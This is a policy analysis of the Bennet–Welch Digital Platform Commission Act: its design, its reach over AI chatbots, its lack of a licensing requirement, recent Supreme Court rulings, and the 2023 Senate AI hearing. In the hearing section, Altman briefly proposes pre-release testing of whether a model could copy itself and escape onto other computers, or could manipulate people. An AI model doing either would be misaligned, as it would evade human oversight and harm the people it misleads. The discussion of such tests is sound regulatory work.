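# The Bennet–Welch Digital Platform Commission bill as a model for licensing AI

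## Expert commissions, licenses and the origins of the bill

The Digital Platform Commission Act is a bill in the United States Senate that would create an agency, the Federal Digital Platform Commission ("the Commission"), to regulate digital platforms such as search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, introduced it in May 2022 ("the 2022 bill") and again in May 2023 with Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat ("the 2023 bill"). Neither version became law.

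The bill is mostly about platforms, but it became a reference point in the argument over licensing artificial intelligence. On May 16, 2023, two days before the second version appeared, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that a federal agency should license the most powerful AI models. Several senators agreed, and Welch brought up the bill. The bill would create the kind of agency that could issue licenses, but it contains no licensing requirement and gives the agency other powers instead. How much this matters depends on two ideas that people often confuse, the independent commission and the license.

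### Commissions and licenses

Most federal agencies have a single head who serves for as long as the president likes. Congress designed independent commissions to have some distance from the president, with several members who serve fixed terms and a limit on how many may belong to one party. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, dates from 1914. It has five commissioners on staggered seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, have the same size and party limit, but their members serve five-year terms.

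Staggered terms leave a new president with commissioners whom a predecessor chose. The FTC's statute protected those commissioners by letting the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." A 2012 report by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, described such protection as independence from political interference, "particularly removal by the President," as quoted by the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

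The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* is based on the FCC's founding statute, the Communications Act of 1934. It provides for five commissioners, whom the president appoints to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and allows no more than three from one party. Some of the wording of these provisions comes from the 1934 act. The Commission would also have to send its investigation reports to any "digital platform or licensee" that someone had complained about, although the bill creates no licensees. The word is a leftover from the 1934 act, whose licensees include broadcasters.

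A license is government permission that a company needs before it may do something, and that the government can refuse or withdraw. A radio or television broadcaster needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which grants one for a fixed term if it finds that the station will serve the public interest. A power company needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission to build a reactor and to run it. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and found the medicine safe and effective.

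The agency regulates companies already in business through rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then decides. Companies keep operating throughout, and the agency investigates and penalizes those that break the rule once it is adopted. If the agency does nothing, their products stay on the market, whereas a product that needs a license would stay off it.

Lawyers blur the difference between licensing and general rules by calling both *ex ante*, "before the event," in contrast to lawsuits over harm already done. A rule that every large platform must publish a yearly risk assessment is ex ante, but a company subject to it doesn't need permission to launch a product. The Commission would write ex ante rules but would not grant permissions.

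### Bennet's case for a new agency

Senator Michael Bennet's argument begins with how slowly Congress acts. In the one-page summary *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), his office criticizes "narrow, reactive solutions after problems have arisen" and expects more of them, because the technology changes quickly and regulating it takes technical knowledge. According to the 2023 bill's findings, the last meaningful federal law on technology or telecommunications passed in 1996, years before many of the largest platforms existed. A standing agency could write and revise rules without waiting for a new act each time.

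*Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022), the announcement from Bennet's office, argues that the agencies already overseeing these companies are not enough. It calls the work of the FTC and the Justice Department admirable but says they lack the expert staff, resources and "tech-oriented culture" for sustained oversight, and that they also have to oversee the rest of the economy. It adds that existing statutes limit them to reacting case by case, and that antitrust and consumer law do not cover harms such as disinformation, addiction and the decline of local journalism.

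Much of this supports expanding the FTC as much as creating a new agency. A House bill from the same year, the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, would have put a new bureau inside the FTC, as Hendrix noted in *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate* (2022). More staff and broader statutes would address most of Bennet's complaints, though the complaint about divided attention is harder to address that way.

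Bennet also cites as precedents the FDA in 1906, the FCC in 1934 and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis, cases in which he says Congress answered a powerful new industry with an expert regulator. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2023) calls this a "consistent pattern." Congress did repeatedly create sector regulators, but they were not all independent commissions. A single official heads the FDA, and another heads the consumer bureau. The FDA's history is also relevant to licensing AI because it shows that a regulator can start without licensing power and gain it later. The 1906 law let the government act against adulterated and mislabeled drugs already on sale. Congress did not require safety review before sale until 1938, 32 years later, after an untested medicine had killed about a hundred people, and it did not require proof of effectiveness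 until 1962.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a dedicated agency predates Bennet's bill. In 2008 the law professors Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale asked whether the country needed a "Federal Search Commission" for search engines. Harold Feld, a lawyer at the Washington consumer group Public Knowledge, widened the question to platforms in general in *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (2019), drawing on a century of telephone and broadcasting law. He left open whether Congress should create a new agency or greatly expand an old one. He was firmer in his later summary, *From the Telegraph to Twitter*, arguing that the industry needs "its own regulator to police the sector."

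Feld's most original contribution was a test for which platforms deserve stricter rules. Market share works badly when the service is free and the market has no clear boundaries, so he proposed measuring the "cost of exclusion," what a person or business loses by being shut out. Following work by Tongia and Wilson, he divided the total value of the network by the number of people outside it, N − n, where N is the number of potential users and n is the number of actual users. As a network grows, its value rises and the number of outsiders falls, so the loss to each outsider climbs steeply. Feld would presume a platform dominant once half of its potential users had joined. The 2022 bill has no such formula, but it has a related idea. Hendrix lists the power to cause serious harm by excluding someone as one characteristic of a "systemically important digital platform," the class that would face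 stricter rules.

Feld also addressed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it should oversee. He thought opponents of regulation had turned a sensible caution into dogma, but he granted that badly designed regulation can serve established companies. He wanted Congress to leave state regulators and other federal enforcers in place as a check on an agency that failed to act.

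The bill's closest precursor was the "Digital Platform Agency" that Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman proposed a year later in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (2020). Axios described them as Democratic former officials in *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency* (2020). Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017 and wrote the foreword to Feld's book. Phil Verveer was an FCC counsel, and Gene Kimmelman worked on antitrust at the Justice Department.

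They thought that antitrust law acts too late, citing the government's case against American Express, which ran from October 2010 to June 2018. They wanted rules set in advance, based on two old common-law duties. The duty of care requires a business to anticipate and limit the harm it may do. Courts held, for example, that railroads had to guard against hot cinders setting fire to barns along the track. The duty to deal requires whoever controls an essential service to serve all comers, as a ferryman had to. The 2023 bill includes both duties as principles for the Commission to follow where "relevant and practical."

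Wheeler and colleagues proposed a Code Council to help write the rules, with half its members from industry and half from the public. The council would have six months to draft a code of conduct. The agency would then take comments for up to three months and adopt, amend or reject the draft by majority vote. If the council failed, the agency could write the rule alone. The proposal was modeled on bodies such as FINRA, through which stockbrokers regulate themselves under SEC supervision. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledged that every company in effect had a veto when the wireless industry negotiated a consumer code, and that a government review had found the SEC's supervision of FINRA uneven. Bennet kept the council but added independent technical experts as a third group alongside industry and public-interest members.

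The three former officials clearly opposed licensing. They wrote that industrial-era "utility regulation," which relied partly on prior approval, is inappropriate for fast-moving digital technology. They answered companies that defended "permissionless innovation" by saying that nobody had proposed making innovators ask for permission. That was a fair answer in 2020, but by May 2023 the head of OpenAI was proposing such a requirement for his own industry.

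So the missing license looks like a design choice, but the reasoning behind it may not carry over to AI. Wheeler and colleagues objected to prior approval because technology moves fast. They objected to after-the-fact enforcement for the same reason, since companies can do as they please until the government catches up. Their middle course was to set rules in advance. That is reasonable when a late rule means another year of unfair search rankings, but less so for products that might do irreversible damage soon after release, which they were not writing about.

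### What became of the bill

Bennet introduced the 2022 bill on May 12, with endorsements from Wheeler, Verveer and Feld. Welch, then in the House of Representatives, sponsored a version there before he won his Senate seat that November. The two senators introduced the 2023 bill on May 18, with changes that made it cover AI-generated content more clearly, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023).

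The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. LegiScan's tracking page, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), lists two sponsors, both Democrats, and only one action, the referral. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025, and the entry *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* in AGORA, an archive of AI-governance documents, marks it "now defunct." In June 2026, Bennet's office page *Comprehensive Regulation of Digital Platforms* still presented the act as his answer to the large technology companies and mentioned no newer version.

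### The law on commissions since 2024

While the bill was stalled, the Supreme Court changed the law it relied on. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of the causes for removal listed in the statute. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss at will those who exercise it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners on the theory that their work was not really executive.

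The decision concerns only the FTC, but its reasoning applies much more broadly. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), lists what the majority counts as executive power: issuing binding regulations, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court. It concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The Court exempted the Federal Reserve the same day because of its "distinct historical tradition," which a new technology regulator could hardly claim.

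The 2023 bill sets five-year terms for commissioners but has no clause limiting the President's power to remove them sooner. The omission was less strange in 2023 than it looks now, because the FCC and SEC statutes have no such clause either and lawyers had long assumed the protection was implied. After *Slaughter*, a five-year term does not protect a commissioner from early removal, and an explicit clause would almost certainly fail in court because the Commission would write and enforce binding rules.

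Congress still has other ways to restrain a president, and the Congressional Research Service suggests two that fit a commission, a supermajority vote and a quorum, which is the minimum number of members who must be present for the agency to act. The 2023 bill sets a quorum of three, which is also the most seats one party may hold. A president could dismiss both members from the other party and the remaining three could keep operating, because vacancies would leave nearly all of the Commission's powers intact. A quorum of four would prevent those three from acting alone, but it would also let either party stop the agency by keeping seats empty.

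The president's power to dismiss commissioners matters more for licenses than for rules. A rule applies to many companies and can be changed only through a public procedure, while a license is a decision about one company. If the president can dismiss the people who make that decision, an AI developer has reason to care what the president thinks of the company. The majority in *Slaughter* would call this accountability, because voters know whom to blame. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, and the three dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given such broad powers to agencies it expected the president to control.

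The Commission's mandate is to regulate platforms "consistent with the public interest, convenience, and necessity." Although broad, it lists seven purposes and would probably survive a claim that Congress had given away its legislative power. The Supreme Court accepted a "public interest" standard for broadcast licenses as early as 1943. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it rejected such a claim 6–3 and let the FCC keep setting the charges that pay for universal telephone and internet service. Congress must state a general policy and mark the boundaries of the agency's authority, but the majority did not require much precision.

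*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) is the bigger obstacle. It ended *Chevron* deference, the forty-year-old practice under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though they still respect discretion that Congress has clearly given an agency. The Commission could therefore expect some latitude in judging whether an algorithm is "fair, transparent, and safe," in the bill's words, but none if it read its general power to make necessary rules as a power to forbid AI models it had not approved. Since 2022, the Court has also required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic importance. If Congress wanted the Commission to license AI, it would have to write the licensing requirement into the statute.

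## What the bill would create and whether it reaches AI companies

The 2023 bill would create an agency that writes rules, investigates companies and fines them. A few words in the definition of a digital platform and in the test for stricter regulation determine whether the agency could use these powers on a chatbot maker. When the sponsors revised the bill to cover AI, they changed the definition but not the test.

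### The Commission's powers

The Commission would regulate platforms for the seven purposes in section 4. Most are familiar aims of communications and consumer law, such as competition, public access and protection from deceptive practices. The purpose that matters most for AI is to assure that platforms' algorithmic processes are "fair, transparent, and safe." An algorithmic process is any computation, including one derived from AI, that processes data to make a decision, generate content or select and order what a user sees. Section 9 lets the Commission make rules to carry out the act through the usual notice and public comment, and requires it to tailor them to a platform's size and dominance.

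Section 10 adds a stricter tier. The Commission must designate a platform as systemically important if the platform is open to the public on one side, has "significant engagement among users," does business across state or national borders, and has a significant nationwide impact. The Commission would define that impact by rule and could consider the platform's daily users, market power, and influence over the news.

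Once the Senate has confirmed three commissioners, the Commission has 180 days to decide whether to write rules for designated platforms on the subjects in section 5(b). These include unbiased algorithms, auditing and explainability, and regular public assessments of the risk from harmful content, with outside auditors to check them. The Commission could consider every subject and adopt no rules. However, it must issue an age-appropriate design code for children within the same 180 days, including a list of prohibited features.

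The Code Council would draft codes and standards for the Commission to adopt, change or reject. Six of its 18 members would represent platforms, with at least three representing designated platforms. Six would come from public-interest groups and universities, and six would be technical experts. Only the platform representatives could have a financial interest in a company that provides online services. This protects against regulatory capture, but an AI researcher who owns shares in an AI company could normally sit on the Council only as a platform representative. If chatbots are not platforms, companies that make only chatbots would have none of the platform seats.

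The Commission could demand "full and complete information," including data flows, from platforms and the companies that control them. Unlike most agencies, it would not need clearance from the White House budget office before collecting information from the public.

Enforcement could be severe. If the Commission believes that someone has violated or will violate the act, it can order them to stop or refrain, or to compensate victims. Anyone who claims damage can complain to the Commission or sue in federal court, and state attorneys general can sue for their residents. A platform that knowingly violates the act also owes a fine, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. Fines for a year may not exceed 15 percent of the platform's global revenue in the previous year, so a platform with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion. That cap suits established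 platforms better than young AI companies, because the Commission could not fine a service that had no revenue the previous year.

Section 20 authorizes $100 million for the first year, rising to $500 million in the fifth, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The schedule begins with fiscal year 2023, which had just over four months left when the senators introduced the bill. They apparently kept the dates from the 2022 version.

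### What the sponsors changed to cover AI

The 2022 bill already mentioned AI, but mainly as a means of ranking and recommending. In the version that Welch introduced in the House, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022), an algorithmic process was one that determined which information users saw and in what order. The 2023 bill made these changes:

- Algorithmic processes now include those that make decisions or generate content.
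- The definition of a digital platform now mentions "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes" among the things a service may offer.
- A new finding is that generative AI threatens to magnify the harms that platforms already cause.
- The Commission must consider rules on auditing, accountability and explainability for designated platforms, and their risk assessments would cover harms from algorithmic processes.
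- The Code Council's remit expressly includes transparency and accountability for algorithmic processes.
- The children's design code is new, as are standards for verifying age. Axios, in *Bennet updates digital agency bill* (2023), reported the design code alongside the AI changes.

The test for systemically important platforms did not change. Bennet's office described it in the same words in its section-by-section summary of the earlier bill, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022* (2022), and in its 2023 summary. Both refer to private groups and "the sharing of posts," terms that describe a social network.

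### Whether a stand-alone chatbot is a platform

At the May 2023 hearing, Altman called ChatGPT a "single-player experience," meaning that people use it one at a time, with no groups or shared posts. The bill defines a digital platform as an online service that acts as "an intermediary facilitating interactions" of two kinds, joined by the word "and." The first is "between users." The second is between users and either the businesses that sell through the service or the service itself, when it offers goods and services directly. The new phrase about AI-generated content is in the description of the second kind.

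If a service must involve both kinds of interaction, the chatbot is not a platform, because its users never interact with one another. This is the most literal reading, and the Congressional Research Service kept the "and" in its summary of the bill. Under it, the 2023 amendment would still cover a chatbot or a feed of generated videos inside a social network. Consumer Finance Monitor, in *Senator Bennet proposes federal commission to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023), described the bill in similarly narrow terms, as a way to oversee "the use of AI by digital platforms."

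But "and" can also join two conditions when meeting either is enough. A pool open "to residents and to hotel guests" is also open to a resident who isn't staying at the hotel. Bennet's office evidently meant the definition this way, because its summary uses "or" instead.

Other parts of the bill support the broader reading. The definition of an algorithmic process gives search results as an example of what platforms display, though an ordinary search engine doesn't connect its users with each other. The bill also exempts companies for which online sales are a trivial part of the business. A furniture maker with a small web shop would rarely need that exemption if a platform had to connect users with each other. The exemption is limited by a clause saying that if a company offers goods or services directly through an online service that is separable from the rest of its business, that service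 "shall be considered a digital platform." The clause doesn't require that users interact. A company could answer that the clause only cancels the exemption and leaves the basic definition in place, but on balance the broader reading is stronger.

A chatbot company facing a large fine would still have good reason to contest it, and since *Loper Bright* a court would decide the question without deferring to the Commission. Small developers would be exempt in any case, and the Small Business Administration would define which developers count as small.

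Even if the Commission won, it probably could not put the chatbot in the stricter tier. Designation is mandatory only when a platform meets all four conditions. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of daily users has an obvious national impact, but it does not have "significant engagement among users." Section 10 also lets the Commission designate platforms "in accordance with this section," but the section gives no other criteria that a chatbot might meet. Without designation, the chatbot's owner would not be subject to the rules on audits, explainability and risk assessment that the sponsors added with AI in mind.

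The Commission could try to impose similar rules on all platforms under section 9, citing its mandate to make algorithmic processes safe. A company would reply that Congress had reserved those requirements for designated platforms, and the Commission could respond that section 5(b) only tells it what to consider first. Neither argument is clearly better. A developer that added group chats or a public feed might end up in the stricter tier, which is a strange result if the concern is what the model can do.

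### The sponsors' intent

The sponsors described the bill's purpose differently when they introduced it. According to Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023), Bennet said an expert agency should "ensure AI tools and digital platforms operate in the public interest," while Welch wanted "comprehensive oversight of social media companies." Nextgov interpreted the bill broadly, reporting that the agency would oversee AI providers.

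Bennet continued to present the bill as an answer to AI. In a June speech, excerpted by his office in *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (2023), he proposed "an FCC for digital platforms" and asked why anyone would expect Congress to regulate technologies "moving at quantum speed like AI." In a September letter to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, Bennet (2023) wrote that "this moment requires a new federal agency" and put his bill forward.

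Bennet clearly wanted the Commission to oversee AI, but courts give a sponsor's speeches less weight than a bill's text. The bill's finding on generative AI only partly supports his position, because it describes AI as worsening the harms of platforms, such as addiction, disinformation and the loss of local news. A court could accept that finding and still conclude that the bill covers AI only where platforms use it.

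### Training, internal use and downloadable models

The bill regulates online services, so it does not cover much of what an AI developer does. Training a model involves no service and no users. A company that uses a model only internally, for example to write its own code, is not an intermediary for anyone, unless a court read "users," which the bill does not define, broadly enough to include the company's staff.

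Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. A website for sharing these models connects users with each other and with developers, so it is probably a platform even on the narrow reading. The Commission could write rules for that website but would have no authority over a copy running on someone's own computer.

| Activity | Platform if both kinds of interaction are necessary? | Platform if either is enough? | Could it meet the test for the stricter tier? |
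|---|---|---|---|
| Social network with a built-in chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stand-alone chatbot | No | Yes | Not without features that connect users |
| Website for sharing models | Probably | Yes | Possibly |
| Training a model | No | No | No |
| Using a model only inside the company | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| Running a downloaded model on one's own computer | No | No | No |

The clause on separable services helps bring a chatbot under the bill, but it also helps exclude the chatbot's owner, because it treats the service as the platform and not the company that owns it. If ChatGPT is separable from OpenAI, the Commission would regulate ChatGPT rather than OpenAI, and the 15 percent cap on fines might apply to ChatGPT's revenue alone. The Commission could still demand information from owners. It could perhaps ask OpenAI how it had trained and tested the model behind ChatGPT,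 if it needed the answers to do its job, but it could not regulate the training itself.

### No license

Under the bill, no company needs the Commission's approval to launch a service or release a model. The bill's only reference to licensing is the word "licensee" in section 6(k), which is left over from the Communications Act of 1934. The bill has at least one other drafting error, in section 6(c)(3), which cites a nonexistent section 9(e) on the "repeal of prior rules."

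The Communications Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as the chapter *Wire or Radio Communication* (2015), has separate parts for common carriers, such as telephone companies, and for radio. The bill mostly follows the common-carrier part. Sections 207 to 209 of the act cover damages, complaints to the FCC and orders to pay money, and section 16 of the bill covers the same subjects in the same order. The bill also has counterparts to the act's sections on a company's liability for its agents, inquiries into its management and the reports it must file. The bill's provisions on court appeals correspond to section 402 of the act, and the opening of the bill's section 4 closely follows the sentence in the act that created the FCC.

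The act's part on radio begins with section 301, which requires a license to transmit, and then covers applications, limits on ownership and sanctions. The bill has no counterpart to any of this. It also omits the act's other example of advance permission, section 214 in the common-carrier part, which requires a carrier to get a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" before it extends its lines.

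Two provisions of the bill come close to advance control. Because the Commission can act against someone who "will violate" the act, it could block the launch of a product that would break an existing rule, but only if it learned of the launch in time. A license would require the company to come to the agency first. Section 15 would let the FTC or the Justice Department, on the Commission's recommendation, reject a merger involving a designated platform even if the merger did not violate antitrust law. That is a kind of prior approval, but it applies to mergers and not to product releases.

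### How long a code would take

Without a licensing requirement, the Commission's influence over AI would depend on having suitable rules in force, and the Code Council is a slow way to get them. The Council must wait at least 180 days after the process begins before voting on a proposed code, and must vote by day 360. The Commission then takes comments for 45 to 90 days. After those 225 to 450 days, the Commission must still decide, explain its decision publicly and complete a formal rulemaking. The summary from Bennet's office describes the 45 to 90 days as a time limit for the Commission's decision, but the bill applies that period only to comments and sets no deadline for the decision.

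AI can change a great deal in that time. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon," the estimated length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it, and most of the tasks involve software. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. For illustration, suppose horizons double every 3.6 months, which is slower than the growth between those two Claude models but faster than the longer-run trend.

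At that rate, time horizons would double about twice in 225 days and about four times in 450 days, so they would be 4 to 17 times as long by the time the final rulemaking began. If the best model had a 12-hour horizon when the Council started work, the best model's horizon would be roughly 50 to 200 hours by then.

Estimates of the growth rate are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. Cotra's 12-hour figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent change either way in the assumed doubling time of 3.6 months would widen the range of growth from 4–17 times to about 4–24 times. At the average pace from 2019 to 2025, which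 Cotra puts at a little less than two doublings a year, horizons would grow only about two to four times. A model's danger also doesn't rise in proportion to its horizon. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that models do worse on messy ones.

The best defense of the bill is that the Commission doesn't have to use the Council. Section 8 leaves the rulemaking power in section 9 intact, and section 5(b) calls for the Council's input only "as appropriate." The Commission itself would draft the children's design code and take it straight to public comment, which suggests that the sponsors expected the Council to be too slow for some purposes. Ordinary rulemaking has no 225-day minimum, although an important rule that companies oppose often takes a year or more. The Commission could also write rules that stay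 useful through several new models, such as a requirement to audit whichever model a service currently uses. A list of specific tests, by contrast, might be out of date before it took effect.

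## How the bill was used in the 2023 Senate debate on AI

Licensing and the Bennet–Welch bill came up separately at the hearing on May 16, 2023. Altman suggested licensing in his opening statement, and Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, responded by calling for a regulator like the one for nuclear power. No one mentioned the bill until late in the questioning, when Senator Cory Booker and then Welch referred to it. Welch then said that an AI system should need a license, but the bill he and Bennet introduced two days later didn't require one.

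Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary subcommittee that held the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), senators of both parties regretted that Congress had left social media alone and wanted to do better with AI. Blumenthal proposed testing, disclosure, limits on certain uses and legal liability in his opening remarks, but did not mention licenses or a new agency.

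### The case for a license

Altman said that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability.

Graham reached the same idea through consumer protection. He saw three ways to protect people from a product: statutes, lawsuits and agencies. He thought no statutes covered AI and lawsuits might not work. He said nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license it, and Altman agreed that AI tools should need licenses too. Graham wanted an agency that could also revoke a license, so that a careless company might go out of business, and Altman said an agency should clearly have that power.

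Sam Altman gave the most detailed version of the licensing proposal when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including one that checked whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would then audit models against the safety standards, so that the public would not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

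Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the threshold should be. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to train a model, though the figure would have to change, and would fall as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder. When pressed for examples, he named the ability to help create new biological agents and the ability to persuade or manipulate people.

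Those two examples would produce very different licensing systems. A pathogen threshold would have covered few models in 2023, because few could have offered serious help with a new pathogen. A persuasion threshold might have covered chatbots already on the market, because Altman had told Hawley earlier that morning that he was already worried about models manipulating voters in the 2024 election. But Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level ability across most tasks, and not for what models could do at the time.

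Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry's methods, also supported an agency, but one modeled on the FDA. A developer would have to make a "safety case," an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside scientists would review it. He cared most about products that reach something like 100 million people, and was content for research to continue and for companies to try products on smaller groups first. He also wanted the agency to monitor products after release and to be able to recall them. Altman spoke of safety standards that a model must pass "before training." Both supported licensing, but they disagreed about when a developer should need permission.

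### Where the bill came in

Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, was the first to mention the bill. He compared AI with cars, which several federal agencies regulate, and said that Welch and Bennet had a bill "trying to regulate in this space," but he did not describe it.

Welch spoke last in the first round. He said he had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and that "we absolutely have to have an agency" for social media and AI, with a scope that Congress would define. He cited as precedents the SEC and the commission that Congress created to restrain the railroads. He said he and Bennet would reintroduce their bill that year.

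Welch also said that two of the three witnesses had endorsed an independent commission, which overstated their agreement. Altman had asked for an agency without saying how it should be run. Marcus had asked for a "Cabinet-level organization," and a cabinet department is run by a single secretary who answers to the president.

After asking about the dangers of creating an agency, Welch returned to Graham's reactor comparison. He said a regulator would do much of what Graham had described, and that just as nobody builds a reactor without a license, "You don't build an AI system without getting a license." Altman called it "a great analogy." This was the only time anyone at the hearing connected the bill's commission with licensing, and Welch did not say that the bill had no licensing requirement. He may have been describing what an agency could eventually do, since he had left its scope open.

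No other senator cited the bill. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, mentioned Bennet only as a sponsor of a separate bill on political advertisements. Still, Axios reported that week that Bennet's idea of a new agency had "gained steam" after the hearing, though it expected Republicans wary of big government to resist. Graham was an obvious exception, but he had specifically endorsed a licensing agency.

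### Existing agencies or a new one

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with the other two witnesses. She wanted "precision regulation," meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier uses, and cited the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as a similar approach. She argued that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that Congress should not delay action on present harms while it created a new regulator. A company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible, whether a person or a program made the decision.

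Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Montgomery agreed immediately. This weakens her argument less than it might seem to, because Congress could give existing agencies more money and authority, just as it could expand the FTC instead of adopting Bennet's plan.

Hirono raised an objection that was harder to answer. She asked how a regulator would sort AI tools by use when the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer may not know what customers will do with it. This favors rules for the model itself, at least for dangers that could arise in many settings. Montgomery's position was also less firm than her exchange with Graham suggested. She told him that some tools might "potentially" need a license, and later told Booker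 that she could "absolutely" envision the need for a specialized agency.

Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology, and asked whether the witnesses had something like the FTC or the FCC in mind. When Altman suggested labels for AI-generated images, she pointed out that Congress could require them without a licensing scheme.

Marcus illustrated the case for licensing with Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model use the internet and work with source code. He said an outside agency should be satisfied about the cybersecurity risks before anyone releases such a product. Auto-GPT was open-source software built on top of existing models, so a threshold based on the computing power used in training would have missed it. Marcus's own focus on products with 100 million users might have missed it too. A licensing rule that covered it would apply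 to the small developers and open-source projects that Altman wanted to spare.

### Capture, lawsuits and small companies

Hawley thought a new agency might work but doubted it. He said agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate" and that this had been happening for a century. He preferred that Congress create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the company, including through class actions.

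Altman thought people could already sue his company. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. It is unclear, for example, who could sue over a flood of misinformation when no single false statement does much damage. Hawley asked whether lawsuits were slower than Congress, and said the threat of a $100 billion judgment would change IBM's behavior long before a verdict. Marcus was open to lawsuits but didn't want to rely on them.

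Hawley was right that companies respond to the threat of a lawsuit, but the threat works best when a victim can show who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay for it, and neither is certain in a catastrophe. He also overstated the choice between a commission and lawsuits. The 2023 bill would have let people sue over violations in federal court, although that is narrower than a right to sue over any harm from generative AI.

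When Welch asked about the dangers of an agency, Altman and Marcus described another form of capture. Altman warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't," and said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. Marcus added that regulation could turn into something like "greenwashing," in which the government appears to act but little changes, and the paperwork keeps small competitors out.

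Altman, the head of a leading company, was asking for a license that his future rivals would need, which was an obvious reason for suspicion. He also told Booker that having few companies at the leading edge has benefits, because the government has fewer to watch. But a high threshold would have burdened OpenAI first, and he repeatedly asked for room for startups, researchers and open-source projects. The risk to competition would come later, when a challenger reached the threshold and faced requirements that the established companies had helped to write.

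Exempting small companies would not fully solve this. Altman conceded that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model," and a small company can also build a dangerous model. The bill would exempt companies based on their size, whereas Altman preferred to require licenses based on what a model can do.

### Whether an agency could keep up

Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without enough money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them." He thought regulation had produced about five failures for every success, and he included the FDA and the SEC in that judgment.

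This problem would affect a licensing agency more than most agencies, because it has to judge a particular model, often while a developer that knows far more about it waits for a decision. If the agency can't evaluate the model independently, it must either delay the release or accept the company's word.

The subcommittee returned to the problem on July 25, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a rough estimate that $10 billion a month was going into startups trying to build AGI (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). At that rate, the $500 million that the Bennet–Welch bill authorized for the Commission's fifth year would equal about a day and a half of investment. A regulator can spend less than the industry because testing a model costs much less than building one, but it needs to compete for some of the same people.

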